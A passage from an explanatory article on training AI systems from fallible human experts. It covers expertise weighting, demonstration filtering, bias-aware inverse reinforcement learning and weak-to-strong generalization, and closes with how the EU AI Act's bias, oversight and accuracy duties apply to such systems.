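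A gentler approach keeps everyone's decisions but counts some for less. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that expert $i$ in situation $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is expert $i$'s skill in situation $s$. An expert with a skill of 1 acts as the best policy would, and one with a skill of 0 picks at random. Training searches for the policy and the skills that together make the recorded decisions most likely. The developers need to know who made each decision, but they don't need several experts to judge the same case, which Dawid and Skene's method requires.

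In a pass/fail task, an expert with a skill of 0.8 is right 90 percent of the time and one with a skill of 0.2 is right 60 percent of the time. One verdict from the stronger expert then carries as much weight as between five and six agreeing verdicts from the weaker one.

In one simulated test, ten demonstrators moved through a grid with obstacles, one almost perfectly and the other nine almost at random. An ordinary clone earned an average reward of 0.18 out of 1, and the weighted model earned 0.91. The gains were smaller with human data, which came from six people of varying skill who steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, the weighted model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the best rival. When both methods were trained on everyone's demonstrations, they tied at 78 percent.

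Weighting can also combine different people's strengths. In another simulation, each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and nearly random at the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 across all three tasks, and the model scored 0.70. But when all three were expert at every task, the model did slightly worse than they did, scoring 0.89 to their 0.94.

The weakness is that the formula treats poor skill as random guessing. Suppose all the inspectors wrongly reject a certain kind of good shaft 60 percent of the time. The formula fits this perfectly if the best policy always rejects such shafts and the inspectors have a skill of 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. It also fits perfectly if the inspectors have full skill and the best policy rejects 60 percent. The correct policy, which always passes these shafts, can't fit as well, because even an expert with no skill would reject only half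 of them under this formula.

Weighting can even remove the right answer from the data. Suppose four of five inspectors reject these polished shafts 90 percent of the time, while the fifth tilts each shaft away from the lamp and rejects only 10 percent. If all five judge the same number of shafts, the best fit treats the four as highly skilled and the fifth as guessing on polished shafts, so it gives her verdicts no weight. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of skill is simple and leave other kinds of error to future work.

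### Filtering out the faulty parts of a demonstration

A person teaching a robot to make coffee may fumble the pod and then close the lid correctly. Discarding the whole demonstration would also lose the correct part, so *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas et al., 2026) tries to remove only the fumble.

Their algorithm first looks for whole demonstrations that differ from most of the others in the actions taken, the path followed or the final state. It then splits every demonstration into steps. For each step, it uses the demonstrations that passed the first check to work out what the robot's situation normally looks like, as a vector of features $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Each moment gets a score for how far it departs from normal,

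$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The algorithm averages the scores over each step and drops the steps with the highest averages. The developer chooses how many to drop.

Sojib and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, mixing an expert's demonstrations with those of five people who had no technical background and were not told to make mistakes. The trained policy succeeded 65 percent of the time with all the data, 71 percent when the researchers removed every demonstration they knew to be faulty, and 73 percent with the filter. On the longest task, removing whole faulty demonstrations lowered the success rate slightly, from 79 percent to 77, while the filter raised it to 87. An earlier method from the same group, which drops whole demonstrations, also averaged 87 percent on that task,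 but its results varied much more.

The filter appeared to help more on a real robot, which had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. The robot completed the task 15 percent of the time when trained on all 60 demonstrations and 70 percent with the filter. But it also completed the task only 15 percent of the time when trained on just the 40 good demonstrations, compared with 45 percent using the earlier method, which can only discard whole demonstrations. This is hard to explain unless some of the "good" demonstrations contained faults or the results vary a lot between training runs. Two of the researchers staged the bad demonstrations for safety reasons, so the mistakes may have been tidier than those of real beginners.

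The filter relies on good demonstrations outnumbering bad ones, so it fails when most experts share an error. If most people grip a hot pan by the rim, the filter treats the few who use the handle as abnormal. Different ways of doing a task don't necessarily cause trouble, however. In a test with 20 demonstrations of grasping a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right and 20 faulty ones, the method GiB uses for its first stage picked out all the faulty ones.

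Sound but rare behaviour is at greater risk of being filtered out. In one coffee demonstration, the robot nudged a pod upright after an error, and the score peaked at that moment because few other demonstrations contained anything similar. Yet a clone that drifts off course needs such examples to learn how to recover. Filtering too much also generally hurts performance. On the nut task, the policy did worse when the researchers removed more or fewer than 40 steps. They could find that number only by measuring the robot's success rate, which is a reference standard.

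### Inferring what the expert wanted

Weighting and filtering both rely on typical behaviour as a guide to what is right. A developer who knows how an expert goes wrong can instead infer the expert's goals from her decisions.

The newsvendor's manager shows how. Her best orders for two products were 225 and 75, and she ordered 180 and 120. Both orders fit a rule in which she starts at average demand, 150, and goes only 40 percent of the way to the best order $q^*$:

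$$q = 150 + 0.4\,(q^* - 150).$$

The firm adds a product with the same demand, but it can't calculate the best order because nobody can say what a disappointed customer costs. The manager has an intuitive sense of that cost and orders 165. Solving the rule for $q^*$ gives 187.5. If the rule is right, this number reflects her knowledge of the customers without her bias.

If the rule is wrong, the correction can do more damage than the bias. Suppose she knows this product well and goes 80 percent of the way to the best order, rather than the assumed 40 percent. The best order is then 168.75. Her order of 165 was 3.75 units too low, and the corrected one is 18.75 too high, five times as far off. The correction helps only if the true figure is below about 57 percent. If 165 was already right, perhaps because she knew the warehouse was short of space, the correction introduces an error that neither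 she nor a simple clone would have made.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) fits a more general description of bias to each demonstrator. In simplified form, person $i$ picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta_i\,[R(s,a) + \varepsilon_i(s,a)]\big).$$

Here $R$ is the shared goal, $\beta_i$ is how precisely person $i$ pursues it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is how far her own valuation departs from it. Low precision scatters her errors, whereas a personal distortion makes her repeat the same mistake, which Beliaev and colleagues' formula can't represent.

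But the demonstrations reveal only the sum of $R$ and $\varepsilon_i$. If everyone overvalues the same thing by the same amount, a fit can add that amount to the shared goal and set every distortion to zero. The method was tested on simulated demonstrators with different levels of precision and accuracy, and on human players of Atari games. The simulations covered only those two kinds of fault, so they can't show how well the method handles others.

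Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies here too, so the firm can't infer the 40 percent in the manager's rule from her orders alone. It got the figure from two products whose best orders it could calculate, and it has to assume she treats the third the same way.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model that already knows a good deal about a task might outperform its teachers without anybody identifying their errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, using a small language model as a stand-in for fallible human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

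$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap.

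The students copied errors, and their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

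To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the combined loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines $f$ as the student's probability, $f_w$ as the supervisor's, $\hat f_t$ as the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$, and CE as cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatched probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts. The extra term raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse.

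The term can help only when the student already favours the right answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a good polished shaft a 0.4 probability of being sound, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the student already rates "pass" as more likely, the loss pulls its probability towards 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, just enough to pass the shaft. If it rates "reject" as more likely, the loss pulls its probability towards 0.32, which is further from the right answer than the supervisor's 0.4. The student therefore needs correct knowledge from a source other than the supervisor. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text before it saw the labels, but a network that has learned about scratches only from the inspectors has no other knowledge to correct the errors that glare causes in their labels.

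A later paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), tried the confidence term on GPT-2 models and found only a slight improvement. This may not contradict the first study, since the GPT-2 models are close in size and the first study also found little benefit across small gaps. Reversing the cross-entropy helped more consistently. The usual version heavily penalises a student for ruling out an answer to which the supervisor gives some probability. The reversed version mainly penalises the student for favouring answers to which the supervisor gives little probability, so the student is freer to commit to a single answer.

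The supervisors in both studies were language models, and human errors may be easier to copy than theirs. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on human writing may learn to represent human behaviour very well, including people's mistakes, whereas their student models had little reason to have learned the quirks of a small model.

### Rules, referrals and withholding the system

A fixed rule doesn't depend on the training data. A car company can add code that stops the car at every stop sign, whatever the network outputs. This is stricter than the penalties that some driving researchers add to imitation, which may only slow the car. An engineer can also read the rule and test it. But, like the rule-based tests described earlier, it works only if the car detects the sign, and it can't cover every exception that an experienced driver would recognise. In the plant, a rule that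 passes every polished shaft with a scratch under 0.10 mm would let the burrs through again. A rule that sends those shafts for a second look would be safer.

Sending cases to people makes sense if they can get information the model lacks. The same inspectors under the same lamp would repeat the glare error, but a technician measuring with a stylus would avoid it. Measuring 5,000 polished shafts a year at five minutes each takes about 417 hours, roughly a quarter of a full-time job.

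To catch an inherited error, the plant has to refer cases to the technician by type, such as everything with a polished surface, whatever the model's confidence. Firms often refer only the cases in which a model has low confidence, which is a good way to catch fitting errors. But a model can have high confidence when it repeats a mistake that nearly all its experts made, and then none of those cases will reach the technician.

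Withholding the system is the safest choice when a mistake could kill someone and nobody can tell how often the model makes it. But the experts will keep working with the same bias the model learned. In the earlier shaft example, the model made slightly more errors than the inspectors with one mix of scratches and less than a third as many with another, so withholding it could prevent few errors or lead to more. Withholding is easier to justify if the firm also uses what it has learned about the bias to correct its experts.

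### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. Article 14 requires them to design systems that people can oversee, including by overriding or stopping the system and staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and, for systems that keep learning in use, measures to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

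None of the three articles explicitly requires a test against anything other than expert opinion. Under Article 10, data should be free of errors as far as possible, but the article doesn't specify how to establish what counts as an error. A company could therefore measure accuracy against labels from the same experts its model imitates. Checking those labels independently would be a natural way to meet the duty to look for bias, but the company would have to choose to do it. Human oversight doesn't replace an independent check, because overseers can share the experts' mistakes.

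The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. The new regulation doesn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 15.

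Coverage of the systems described so far is uneven:

- **Hiring and admissions.** Annex III includes both, so tools like Pymetrics' would have to comply from December 2027. A program like the one at St George's might escape, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.
- **Medicine.** Software that reads medical images is generally high-risk if it needs approval from an outside body as a medical device. The later date applies. Emergency triage systems are in Annex III.
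- **Cars and trains.** Articles 10, 14 and 15 don't apply to them directly. Legislators are to write corresponding requirements into the rules for each sector.
- **Machinery.** The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same category as cars, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.
- **Inspection and stock control.** Systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety don't count as safety components, though a system whose failure would endanger people does. A camera that checks garden-pump shafts is therefore outside. One that checks reactor-pump shafts is a harder case, because it isn't part of the pump. Software that only orders stock isn't on either list.

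According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines may settle some borderline cases.

Testing whether a hiring model treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law normally restricts processing such data. The new Article 4a makes testing easier by letting companies that build or use AI systems process this data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may process it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't work, and they must delete it afterwards. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article creates no duty to look for bias.

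Other laws apply in the meantime, including those against discrimination. But as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, most anti-discrimination laws protect only certain characteristics, such as skin colour. If a model wrongly rejects everyone who plays a game slowly, those people may have no claim unless slow players come disproportionately from a protected group.

If a company lawfully put a model on the market before the relevant date, the Act also generally lets it keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends that exemption. Retraining a model to remove an inherited error might count as such a change, which would give the company a reason to leave the error alone.
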